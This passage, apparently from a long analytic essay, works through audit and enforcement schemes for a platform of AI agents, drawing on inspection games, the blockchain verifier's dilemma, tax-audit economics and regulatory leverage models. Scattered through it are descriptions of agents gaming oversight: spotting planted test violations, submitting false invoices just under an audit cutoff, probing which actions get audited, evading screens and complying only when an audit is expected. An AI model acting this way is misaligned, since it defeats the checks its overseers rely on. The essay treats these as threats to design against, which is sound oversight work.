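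Publishing the number of audits each day would prevent this, because operators could then estimate the audit rate from all 10,000 agents, not just their own. The platform could also make the draw checkable. It could log the day's actions, combine each action's identifier with a random number that an outside body publishes afterwards, and audit the actions whose results fall in the lowest 6.25%. Anyone could repeat the calculation and see whether the platform had skipped an audit.

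A published quota guarantees the number of audits but not their quality. If bored auditors glance at each record and catch 40% of violations instead of 80%, the platform still meets its quota but needs to audit twice as often for the same deterrent effect.

### Paying for catches

Another option is to give the auditing to someone whose pay depends on it. Agarwal and colleagues note that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment when the principal has none, but that this creates scope for collusion. In the running example, a caught violator stands to lose 200 and the auditor earns 40 for reporting the violation, so any bribe between 40 and 200 leaves both better off.

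Even an incorruptible auditor is hard to pay properly if the platform sees only the number of catches. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies an authority in this position. Few catches can mean that the auditor rarely checked or that the audits deterred violations. Suppose again that agents' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20. If the auditor checks 2.5% of actions, 80% of those checked are violations, and it catches 160 a day. If it checks 10%, only 20% of those checked are violations, and it also catches 160 a day. The platform can't tell the two cases apart, so the auditor will check only 2.5%, which takes less work.

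Rewarding catches can produce an audit rate of at most 6.25%. At that rate, catches peak at 250 a day and half the agents still violate. Doubling the penalty halves the maximum audit rate to 3.125%, and half the agents still violate. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that a heavier expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, for the same reason.

Blockchain researchers study a purer form of this problem, which they call the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, and some of them earn money by checking what others submit. *It Takes Two* (2024) states the dilemma as a theorem: as the share of cheats falls towards zero, no bounded reward for catching one can cover the cost of checking. With the platform's numbers, an auditor breaks even on a reward of 40 when 12.5% of actions are violations, 5,000 when 0.1% are, and 50,000 when 0.01% are. Paying auditors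 for catches can make violations rare but cannot eliminate them, because auditors would earn nothing if there were no violations to catch.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) finds the same obstacle in schemes for checking that someone trained a machine-learning model as promised. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) simulated a large blockchain and found that small participants are the most tempted to skip checks, and that the problem gets worse when fewer transactions are invalid. It suggests making sure that some transactions are invalid.

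### Planted violations

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations. TrueBit forces the computer doing the work to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, and a checker who reports the error wins a jackpot. Checkers cannot predict which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check all of them carefully even if nobody ever cheats.

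A platform could do the same with its own test agents. Suppose it draws the 625 daily audits itself, plants violations in 1% of actions and pays the auditor 500 for each one found. An audit then earns 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4 on average, which equals its cost. The auditor finds about five planted violations a day, so the platform pays 2,500, the same as if it reimbursed the cost of honest auditing. With one planted violation per thousand actions, the reward would have to be 5,000 and the auditor would earn one about every two days. TrueBit's designers worried about much lower rates, since checkers may give up if rewards are too rare.

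Unlike quotas and bounties, plants also let the platform measure the detection probability *d* directly, because it knows where they are. Over a hundred days, the auditor would see about 625 plants, enough to estimate *d* to within roughly three percentage points.

All this fails if the auditor can recognise planted mistakes. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) discusses blockchain systems that accept transactions unless someone challenges them, and warns that checkers may look only at the participants known to make deliberate mistakes. An auditor that did this would catch every planted mistake and miss all the others. An AI auditor might be especially good at spotting plants, given that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending business as a test. The paper also raises the question of who would pay the penalties for deliberate mistakes, though a platform can waive them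 for its own test agents.

It suggests instead hiding "Easter eggs" in honest records, small rewards that only a proper search would find. These reward the auditor even when everyone behaves, without anyone having to fake a violation. Finding one proves that the auditor read the record, but not that it would have recognised a breach.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) ask how a government should pay the private auditors of AI companies. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually imitate whoever does best. A good auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time but earns 1 less than a bad one, which detects nothing. The companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how safe to be.

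Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught has almost no effect in this model, and raising the bounty doesn't help. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so a good auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors then learn not to spend money on good audits, and companies become unsafe again. In the inspection game, a higher reward did reduce violations because the agent could not see whether an audit was coming. A platform that pays for catches should therefore publish its overall audit rate but keep agents from finding out which auditor they will get or how thorough the check will be.

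Bova et al. instead recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who fail to catch an unsafe company. Good auditors then keep their pay because the companies they watch behave safely. A payment of 1.2, slightly more than the extra cost of being a good auditor, was enough to make good auditing common where it mattered most, though some auditors still became complacent and let unsafe behaviour return. Adding bounties made the scheme less effective.

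The weak point is the assumption that the government finds out about every violation an auditor misses. If the government learned of only one in five, a bad auditor would usually keep its pay, and the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1. A second auditor who repeats a random share of the audits can raise the chance that a missed violation is found, and researchers have tried such repeat checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

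## How to spread a limited number of audits over many agents

So far the platform has audited every action at the same rate. But a refund claim for 500 deserves more attention than a claim for 5, and some agents behave more suspiciously than others. The number of audits may also be fixed, since a platform can't hire and train reviewers quickly. The platform then has to decide which actions to audit.

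### Checking what people report

Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who cannot see what a project earned without a costly audit. If repayments depended on unaudited reports, the borrower would always report whatever made the repayment smallest, so every unaudited borrower must repay the same amount. Under certain assumptions, the best contract then looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either repays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy, is audited and pays less.

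Under this contract, the investor audits every report of earnings below a fixed cutoff and no others. Townsend showed that random audits can do better. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the borrower owes 60 in the good case and 30 in the bad one. A borrower caught lying loses everything. If the investor audits every low report, a borrower who earned 100 keeps 40 by being honest and nothing by lying, which is a much stronger threat than necessary. If the investor instead audits a low report with probability *p*, the liar keeps 70 with probability 1 − *p*, so auditing 43% of low reports is enough to make lying unprofitable. If the borrower's satisfaction grows with the square root of what they keep, about 24% is enough.

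Others extended the idea to taxes. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) summarises a 1987 paper by Border and Sobel, in which they chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found that it is generally best to audit some reports at random and to reward audited taxpayers who told the truth.

Such a reward works like a larger penalty, because a violator who gets caught misses out on it. If the platform paid 40 to every agent that passed an audit, the penalty would in effect rise from 200 to 240, and the audit rate could fall from 6.25% to 5.2%. The rewards would cost about 20,800 a day and save only about 420 on audits, so the platform would have to recover the money with a fee of about 2.1 per action. Rewards therefore make sense only if operators could not pay a larger penalty. They also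 require commitment, because without commitment a bonus for compliance increases violations.

### Setting a different audit rate for each claim

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the others respond to it. One example is a security game, in which a defender spreads patrols over several targets and an attacker who knows how likely each target is to be patrolled chooses where to strike. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on this idea. In an audit game, the auditor may also choose how heavily to punish.

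*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a version with many agents. Each agent has a private type, such as the true size of a loss it wants refunded, and reports a type that may be false. Higher reported types receive larger payments. The auditor announces an audit vector, which lists an audit probability for each type an agent can report. Audits never err, and the penalty for a false report is at least as large as the payment.

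An agent that falsely reports type *k* receives on average

pay(*k*) − *p*ₖ × pen(*k*),

where *p*ₖ is the audit rate for that report and pen(*k*) is the penalty. This amount does not depend on the agent's true type, so the most profitable lie is the same for everyone. Agents whose honest payment is smaller than the value of that lie will tell it, and agents whose honest payment is larger will report truthfully. Das and colleagues call this a threshold structure. Only the lower types lie, and they all claim to be types at or above the threshold.

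Suppose there are three types of agent with payments of 1, 2 and 3, and penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. To keep everyone honest, the auditor has to make every lie worth less than 1, so it must audit just over 28.6% of the middle claims and 44.4% of the top claims. It can do fewer audits by checking just over 22.2% of the top claims and none of the middle ones. The lowest agents then claim the middle payment, and everyone else is honest.

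The better policy depends on how many agents there are of each type. The auditor cannot tell honest top claims from false ones, so it has to audit both at the same rate. If most agents really are top types, these audits become very expensive. In simulations by Das and colleagues, the best policy in that case was to let everyone claim the top payment.

### A case with two types

Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor, so the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

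In the simplest example, half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An audit costs 1, and an agent caught falsely claiming 2 gets a penalty of 4. If the auditor checks a fraction *p* of high reports, an agent who deserves 1 gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying. The auditor therefore has to audit more than 25% of high reports to deter lying, which is the deterrence condition with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4. Auditing low reports would be pointless, because no agent gains by claiming too little.

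Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the auditor earns almost 1.875 per agent. At exactly 25%, all the low agents might lie, which would leave the auditor with 0.25. There is no best audit rate, because for any rate above 25%, a slightly lower one that is still above 25% would earn more. The platform should set the rate slightly too high rather than risk setting it too low, since one percentage point too much reduces the auditor's earnings by 0.005 per agent, while one point too little reduces them by about 1.6.

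### Finding the best rates quickly

With many types, there are too many audit vectors to try them all. Das and colleagues show that the auditor can simplify the search by choosing the lowest type that will stay honest and the one false report that all lower types will make. For each such pair, the auditor needs to check only two vectors. One makes the lie worth slightly less than the lowest honest type's payment, and the other makes it worth slightly more than the payment of the type just below. Both make every other lie slightly less attractive than the chosen one. Vectors in between cannot earn the auditor more than both, because the auditor's earnings change linearly between them.

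With 100 types there are about 10,000 candidates, and the algorithm evaluates each one almost instantly by reusing running totals. The result can be as close to optimal as the auditor likes. If the auditor does not know how common each type is, a learning version of the algorithm tries out candidates over many rounds, and its average shortfall compared with the best fixed vector shrinks towards zero.

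Das and colleagues prove that an auditor who can buy any number of audits gains nothing by looking at the day's reports before setting the audit rates. This holds if no single agent can noticeably change the overall mix of reports and penalties do not grow proportionally faster than payments. A penalty that takes back the payment and adds a fixed fine meets the second condition. Looking first does not help because agents respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, and the auditor could have announced those rates from the start.

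If an auditor can perform only a fixed number of audits, its audit rate falls as the number of claims rises. Suppose the two-type case has 10,000 agents and the auditor can perform 1,500 audits. If everyone is honest, the auditor checks 30% of the 5,000 high reports, which is enough to deter lying. If all the low agents lie, it checks only 15% of the 10,000 high reports, which is too few. Das and colleagues show that with 2,500 audits or fewer, no policy can rule out everyone claiming the high payment.

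### How violators protect one another

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a screen flags every violator and nobody else, but the platform can audit only 300 flagged actions a day. Once more than 300 actions are flagged in a day, each violator's chance of being audited falls as more agents violate.

| Violators per day | Chance that a violator is audited | Average profit from violating |
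|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | −150 |
| 1,000 | 30% | −38 |
| 4,800 | 6.25% | 0 |
| 8,000 | 3.75% | +4 |
| 10,000 | 3% | +5.2 |

Two outcomes are stable: nobody violates, or everyone does. If nobody violates, an agent that starts is certain to be audited, so none does. If everyone violates, the audit rate is 3%, so no agent has a reason to stop. The tipping point is 4,800 violators. Below it, agents drift towards compliance, and above it, towards violation. An update that makes one popular model more willing to cheat could push the number of violators past 4,800 in a day.

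Economists call this effect congestion. Bassetto and Phelan (2008), in *Tax Riots*, proved that it affects a standard, supposedly optimal tax scheme. The scheme audits at random and punishes under-reporting, but it also has a bad equilibrium in which households under-report because they expect others to. A huge penalty could make up for scarce audits, but the law often forbids one. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, note that the US tax authority can audit fewer than 1% of returns a year, and that the penalty for negligent under-reporting is 20% of the unpaid tax.

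Because both outcomes are stable, a temporary increase in audits can have a lasting effect. If all 10,000 agents are violating, the platform needs slightly more than 625 audits a day to make compliance worthwhile. The extra 325 audits cost 1,300 a day, but the platform can return to 300 once there are fewer than 4,800 violators. It also ends up punishing less, because 300 audits a day lead to 240 penalties when everyone is violating and none when everyone is complying.

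Acting early takes far fewer extra audits. At 5,000 violators, 313 audits would be enough to make that number start falling, only 13 more than usual. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, similarly conclude that enforcement has more impact before an illegal market has grown.

### Auditing in a known order

The platform can also escape the bad outcome without any extra audits. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer proposed concentrating enforcement on a few offenders until they comply, then using the freed capacity on the next group. Kleiman gave a simple example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each follow a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one person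 per round. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so neither has a reason to comply. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too, and nobody is punished.

Chassang and colleagues prove that a known order leaves only the good equilibrium, for any number of people. Choosing at random among those who haven't complied also allows a bad one. With a long list, however, the last person has to trust that everyone higher up will work out the same argument.

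The platform can shorten the argument by dividing the agents into groups, for example of 4,000, 4,000 and 2,000, and auditing flagged agents in a later group only when audits are left over from the earlier ones. Even if the whole first group violated, each member would face a 7.5% chance of an audit, which is more than the 6.25% needed. The first group therefore complies whatever the other agents do. Each member of the second group then faces at least a 7.5% chance, and each member of the third at least 15%.

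Agents that never comply are a bigger problem. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 agents are so badly built that they violate whatever the penalty, and they are spread evenly down a strict list. The 300 audits run out halfway, so agents in the lower half can violate safely. This matches a formula from Chassang and colleagues, in which the share of the list that complies is the number of audits divided by the number of people who cannot comply. Random selection would work better here if the other agents were already complying, because any agent that joined the 600 would face the same 50% chance of an audit as they do. The platform should therefore suspend agents that never comply or put them at the end of the list. Chassang and colleagues similarly rank people by how much money the authorities can expect to collect from them per unit of enforcement capacity.

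In laboratory experiments by the same team, selecting people in a known order collected more than selecting them at random, but only when participants received updates on their position as others paid. With updates, people don't have to predict what everyone ahead of them will do. Updates work best if people also have a reason to pay early, since otherwise everyone may wait for the next update.

*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) then tested the idea on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were late with their property taxes. The district could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month. In the control group, it told everyone at once that they owed money, sent legal warnings to most of them, and later seized money mainly from those who owed most. In the other group, it gave the 400 people at the top of a ranking about six weeks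 to pay, and others moved up as people paid. The district seized money 533 times under the ranking and 531 times in the control group, but the ranking brought in 9.2% more tax. Correcting for a few very large payments reduces the difference to 7.5%. The district also sent about a third as many notices and warnings under the ranking.

The improvement is useful but much smaller than the theory predicts. People took time to respond, and telling them they were at the back of the queue made them slightly less likely to pay. Legal warnings worked about as well as a place at the front of the queue, even though the district rarely followed them up. Software that tracks actual enforcement might ignore such warnings. The district also knew exactly who owed what, while a platform would first need a reliable way to identify likely violators.

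### Ranking agents against one another

A platform without a reliable screen can still compare agents and audit the ones that look worst. Each agent then wants to look better than the others. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, study this approach with two people and an authority that sees an imperfect sign of what each person did but can investigate only one of them. Among all rules that treat the two alike, investigating the one who looks worse makes honesty an equilibrium in the widest range of circumstances and serious crime an equilibrium in the narrowest.

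A fixed cutoff is less dependable than a contest, which always uses exactly the audits available. Bond and Hagerty give the example of a tax inspector who promises to audit every return with deductions above $100,000. If unusually many returns exceed that amount, the inspector cannot keep the promise.

Auditing whichever of two agents looks worse does not prevent crime waves, though. Suppose the gain from a violation is 10, the penalty is 16, audits are perfect, and a violator looks worse than an honest rival 90% of the time. If the rival is honest, a violator's expected penalty is 14.4, so violating isn't worthwhile. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of being audited and an expected penalty of 8, so both keep violating.

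On the platform, a contest would audit the 300 most suspicious of each day's 10,000 actions. Agents could not know the cutoff in advance, because it would depend on what the other agents did that day. But if most agents inflated their invoices by 10%, an invoice inflated by that much would look normal.

Bond and Hagerty also find that marginal deterrence is much more useful during a crime wave, because few honest people are left who might be tempted by the lighter penalties. A platform might therefore use the maximum penalty for all violations in normal times and reduce it for small ones if violations become widespread.

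### When better monitoring only adds work

A small improvement in monitoring may not be enough to relieve congestion. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful practice, which the regulator must then detect again. In the model's three equilibria, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or redesigns repeatedly. AI monitoring can end the repeated redesign only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that threshold, the regulator detects more violations, but total harm may not fall.

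For example, suppose an agent gains 10 a day from a harmful practice. When the platform recognises the practice, the agent pays a penalty of 50 and spends 30 on a new version. This is profitable if recognition takes more than eight days. If better monitoring cuts the time from 40 days to 10, the platform handles four times as many cases, but the agent still does harm every day. If the platform recognises each version in under eight days, the agent stops redesigning. But if AI also cuts the agent's redesign cost from 30 to 10, the platform has to recognise each version within six days. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the regulator's threshold rises when the firm uses AI too.

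They add that false positives matter as much as detection when people have to review what the AI flags. In the running example, the screen has been perfect so far. Suppose it still flags every violator but also flags some honest agents, and the platform audits 300 flagged actions at random. Deterrence then fails once there are more than 4,800 flags in total.

| Share of honest agents flagged | Flags per day if everyone complies | Violators at the tipping point |
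|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4,800 |
| 5% | 500 | 4,526 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,333 |
| 50% | 5,000 | none: violating always pays |

If a screen catches every violator but also flags 5% of honest agents, it works nearly as well here as a perfect one. If it flags 40% of honest agents, the platform is in a fragile state, and at 50% the good outcome disappears.

### Random or targeted audits

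Purely random audits avoid congestion, because 300 audits spread over 10,000 actions give every agent a 3% chance of an audit whatever the others do. But 3% is too low to deter anyone in the running example. Targeting can raise a lone violator's chance to 100% with the same 300 audits, so a platform with few audits has to use some targeting.

Agents may learn what triggers an audit and avoid it. Suppose the violations are false invoices, and the platform audits every invoice above 20 and no others. Agents will then submit false invoices for exactly 20 and never be caught. AI models have clustered just below an audit threshold in this way during training. Keeping the cutoff secret helps only for a while, because an operator with 1,000 agents could submit invoices of many sizes and see which are audited.

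A better policy is to raise the audit rate with the size of the invoice. In the running example, the break-even rate is 3.1% for an invoice of 5, 6.25% for one of 10 and 25% for one of 40. If the platform audits slightly more often than this, no false invoice is profitable, and it can publish the whole schedule. Splitting a large false invoice into smaller ones doesn't help either, since four for 10 carry the same total expected penalty as one for 40.

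If every false claim is worth the same, a uniform audit rate is best. Das and colleagues show that when applicants are simply accepted or rejected, checking all accepted applicants at the same rate makes lying as unattractive as possible on a fixed budget. When claims differ in value and the number of audits is fixed, a cutoff can still be useful if the audits above it are random. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find that the best way to divide a good among agents who all want more combines a cutoff with targeted random audits. It also adjusts how much agents receive to reduce what they can gain by lying.

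Agents may also learn to evade the screen. The platform can guard against this by auditing some actions at random, flagged or not. If 50 of the 300 audits are random, an agent that has found a way around the screen faces a 0.5% chance of an audit. The usual penalty of 200 would not deter it, but a penalty of 2,500 would. The platform could reserve that penalty for agents that deliberately evade the screen, so that an agent's ordinary mistake does not ruin its operator.

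## When to audit, and how past conduct should count

An agent that has just been audited may conclude that it is safe for a while. Whether that is true depends on how the platform times its audits and uses the results.

### A fixed number of audits

Melvin Dresher studied a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than days. The other side can break the rule once and sees every inspection, so it knows how many are left. Von Stengel restates and generalises the game. The violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. With one inspection and two days, the violator's payoffs are as follows.

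| | Inspect on day 1 | Save the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Violate on day 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Wait | +1 | 0 |

A violator who waits gains 1 if the inspector has already used the inspection, because day 2 is then safe, and gains nothing if the inspection is still to come. If the inspector inspects on day 1 with probability *p*, the violator gains 1 − 2*p* on average by violating at once and *p* by waiting. These are equal when *p* is one third. The violator also chooses day 1 a third of the time, and gains a third on average.

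Longer games reduce to the same kind of table. With three days, the payoffs from waiting become the values of the games that could follow, which are 1 if the inspection has been used and one third if it hasn't. The inspector inspects on the first day with probability one quarter, and the violator's expected payoff is one half. Von Stengel solves this recursion for any number of days, inspections and intended violations. If penalties are proportional to gains, the inspector's best probabilities depend only on the days and inspections left, so it can play correctly without knowing whether it has already missed a violation.

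Suppose that audits never miss, with the platform's gain of 10 and penalty of 200. Over 30 days, an agent that can violate once earns 5.9 on average if the platform has one audit for it, 3.0 if it has two and 1.2 if it has three. Two audits in 30 days is a rate of 6.7%, above the break-even rate of 5%, but deterrence still fails because the agent can see when its audits have run out. If the platform hid the two audits and placed them at random, the agent would lose 3.3 on average by violating. A separate draw every day at the same rate works equally well even if agents see every audit, because past audits don't help them predict future ones. The only drawback is that some agents will get four audits in a month and others none.

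### Surprise or schedule

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that American nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern.

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) explain when it helps to make inspections unpredictable. In their model, a firm's quality changes gradually with its effort, an inspection reveals the current quality, and the firm cares about its reputation rather than fines. Effort today improves that reputation only if its effect lasts until the next inspection.

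For example, suppose an operator has to keep its agent's price list accurate. The effect of a day's work fades at a rate of 10% a day, and the work is worthwhile only if about half the effect is left at the next audit. Scheduled audits then have to come at least every 6.9 days. If audits are random and equally likely every day, they can be 10 days apart on average. The schedule is wasteful because it has to motivate the operator on the day after an audit, when the next one is furthest away, and so motivates it more than necessary on all other days.

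Much of this advantage disappears if auditors can read a complete log of everything since the last audit. Slacking off after an audit is then no safer than slacking off before it. But once an agent has committed a violation that the next audit is sure to reveal, the threat of a penalty no longer deters it from further violations before that audit, unless each one increases the penalty.

Scheduled reviews are better when the main purpose is information. Auditing an agent again the next day reveals little, because hardly anything can have changed. Where both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy is to leave an agent alone for a fixed period after each audit, then audit some agents as soon as the period ends and the rest at random with a constant probability.

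Whether audits should be random or scheduled also depends on the agent's task. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises a result for inspectors who can commit to a policy: random inspections are best if the task is to prevent a breakdown, and scheduled ones are best if it is to achieve a breakthrough. This is because neglect affects how long the job lasts. An agent that neglects a safety system may cause a breakdown that ends its job before next month's audit, so only the chance of an audit today deters it. An agent that neglects its research delays the discovery and keeps its job for longer, so an audit next month can still deter it.

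### Schedules as a substitute for commitment

These arguments for surprise all assume that the auditor can be trusted to carry out random audits. Achim and Knoepfle's own model, first circulated as a Bonn discussion paper in 2021, drops that assumption. In it, an agent works to stay compliant and reports any lapses, while the inspector would rather avoid the cost of inspecting. In the best equilibrium for the inspector, the agent always makes full effort and reports truthfully, and the inspector inspects at fixed intervals.

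A fixed schedule gives the inspector a reason to keep inspecting. If an inspection is due on Tuesday and nobody comes, the agent knows at once that the inspector has stopped, and it stops making an effort. Under a random policy, the agent can't tell whether the inspector skipped an inspection or none was drawn for that day. An inspector would also randomise between Tuesday and Friday only if she were equally well off with either in the long run, so she loses nothing by always choosing Tuesday.

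Scheduled inspections depend on compliance being persistent. A bank with sound risk controls on Monday will probably still have them on Tuesday, so an occasional inspection gives some evidence about the days in between. As persistence approaches zero, the cost of scheduled inspections grows without limit. This is a serious problem for software, which can follow the rules for the one action it expects to be audited and break them on the next. A platform without complete logs therefore can't rely on a schedule.

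An auditor with many agents can make its commitment to random audits credible by publishing them, as Achim and Knoepfle suggest. They also describe German banking supervision, in which one authority schedules audits and another carries them out, so the authority that decides on an audit has no reason to skip it to save money. In their model, random audits are cheaper than scheduled ones when the auditor can commit to them.

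### Announcing where the audits will be

A platform with very few audits can deter more violations by announcing in advance which agents it might audit. Suppose it can run 300 audits a day and has no screen to flag suspects. Spreading them evenly across 10,000 agents gives an audit rate of 3%, which deters nobody. If the platform instead announces that all 300 will fall on 4,700 agents chosen at random, each of those agents faces a 6.4% chance of an audit, which is enough to make it comply. The other 5,300 violate, as they would have under the even spread.

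Edward Lazear argued in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise, as Varas and colleagues summarise it. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, use similar reasoning to explain why police sometimes watch one place intensively for a while, and find support for it in Belgian traffic data. The police can choose the place arbitrarily, but drivers have to know which place they chose.

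The argument assumes that agents have similar gains, so that a 3% audit rate deters none of them. If gains are instead spread evenly between 0 and 20, a 3% rate deters 24% of the 10,000 agents, or 2,400. Auditing half the agents at 6% and the rest not at all deters 48% of 5,000, which is also 2,400. The platform should find out how much gains vary before it tells half its agents that they won't be audited.

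### A lenient group and a strict one

The platform can also divide agents by past conduct. Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988 to explain why many firms obey environmental rules despite rare inspections and small fines. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. Firms caught violating the rules in the lenient group move to the strict one, and firms found complying there have a chance to return.

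Suppose the platform can charge at most 50 for a violation, and an audit always detects one. Without groups, it would have to audit 20% of actions to deter a violation that gains an agent 10. With groups, it audits a share *p*₁ of actions in the lenient group and *p*₂ in the strict one. It charges nothing for a violation in the lenient group and 50 in the strict one, and returns every strict-group agent that passes an audit to the lenient group.

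Consider an agent that violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the total value of its present and future profits in each group, and let β be the weight it gives to tomorrow's profits compared with today's. Then

*V*₁ = *g* + β[(1 − *p*₁)*V*₁ + *p*₁*V*₂]

*V*₂ = β[(1 − *p*₂)*V*₂ + *p*₂*V*₁].

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the value of being in the lenient group:

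*V*₁ − *V*₂ = *g* / [1 − β(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)].

In the strict group, complying brings a chance *p*₂ of returning, while violating brings *g* and a chance *p*₂ of paying *F*. The agent complies there if

β*p*₂(*V*₁ − *V*₂) ≥ *g* − *p*₂*F*.

With β at 0.99 and audit rates of 1% and 6%, *V*₁ is about 875 and *V*₂ about 749, a difference of 126. The chance of returning is worth 0.99 × 6% × 126, or about 7.5. Violating brings a gain of 10 and an expected penalty of 3, so it is worth 7. The agent therefore complies in the strict group, even though the gain from violating exceeds the expected penalty. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage.

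Each agent violates for about 100 days, gets caught, complies for about 17 days and then starts violating again. At any time, a seventh of the agents are complying, and the platform does 171 audits a day. Auditing a fixed, announced seventh of the agents at a rate of 20% a day would take 286 audits a day.

Getting every agent to comply takes at least as many audits under this scheme as under a uniform audit rate. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, explains that an agent that always complies loses nothing by being moved to the strict group, since it would comply there too. With a penalty of 50, the platform would have to audit 20% of actions in the lenient group to deter violations there as well, the same rate as without groups. It could make the strict group unpleasant even for honest agents, for instance by delaying their payments,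 but that amounts to a penalty beyond the cap.

Friesen also shows that the audits in the lenient group are unnecessary. If the platform randomly moves 1% of the lenient group to the strict group each day, agents spend as much time in each group as before and have the same reason to comply in the strict one. The platform then needs only 86 audits a day. This version is not feasible when the platform wants most agents to comply or when the gain is large compared with the penalty. Operators may also resent having their agents put in the strict group by chance rather than for an offence.

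Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students. Inspectors checked 20% of decisions in the lenient group, where the fine was 50, and 50% in the strict group, where it was 300. In one treatment, complying cost 200, and a student who passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, less than the cost of complying, yet 63% of decisions there were compliant, compared with 11% in the lenient group. The theory predicts 100% and 0%. The prospect of returning to the lenient group increased compliance, but students did not always choose the more profitable option. Taxpayers' behaviour after real audits is less consistent.

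### A third group, and penalties that rise

Joseph Greenberg's 1984 scheme adds a third group for habitual offenders, which nobody leaves. Suppose the platform audits every action in that group and sends agents there if it catches them violating in the strict group. An agent caught in the strict group now loses all its future profits from cheating, not just 50. Audit rates of 5% in the lenient group and 3% in the strict one can then keep 62.5% of agents compliant, with only 375 audits a day.

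This scheme fails if audits produce false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest agent in the strict group has a 0.15% chance each day of being moved to the third group by mistake. The average agent would be there within about three years, and the platform would eventually be auditing all 10,000 agents every day. Cason and Gangadharan point out that any false alarm rate above zero eventually has this result. A platform that wants a third group therefore has to let agents leave it.

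Penalties that rise with each offence have a similar weakness, because they punish the first offence lightly. Harrington's scheme does this deliberately, since a heavy fine in the lenient group would weaken the incentive to return to it. But a platform with the resources to deter everyone would only weaken deterrence by being lenient on first offences.

The best reason for leniency is the risk of punishing honest agents. At an audit rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest agent gets a wrongful penalty about every 100 days. If the platform warns, rather than penalizes, an agent with no other finding in the past 30 days, it avoids about three quarters of these penalties. But a calculating agent can then break the rules until its first warning, which takes five days on average, and behave for the next 30.

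When the platform catches an agent, it can also audit the agent's past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by James Alm and colleagues in which a detected tax cheat was certain to be audited for either later years or earlier ones. Auditing later years produced less compliance, because people could cheat until caught and then report honestly while the audits lasted, but they couldn't change what they had reported in earlier years. Regulators often can't measure last year's pollution, but a platform with logs can audit an agent's past month. An agent that had violated every day would then owe 50 for each of 31 violations, or 1,550. An agent that violates only once would still owe 50, so this deters repeated violations better than isolated ones.

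### What changes when the agent is software

The two-group calculation assumes that an agent knows which group it is in and cares about getting out. A software agent may start each task with no memory of earlier ones. If it can't tell the groups apart and violates in both, it never passes an audit in the strict group and stays there. It still earns 10 a day and loses 3. The platform then does 600 audits a day without making any agent comply. Telling the agent which group it is in at the start of every task would fix this with little effort, provided that the agent takes its future profits into account.

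An agent has less reason to do so if it may soon be replaced. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of replacement every day and gives no weight to what its successor earns. The strict group's 6% audit rate is then too low, and the platform needs a rate of about 9%. The problem is worse if the operator makes the decisions and each replacement starts with a clean record, because the operator can then leave the strict group immediately by swapping the agent. Records tied to the agent are therefore less useful when new identities are cheap.

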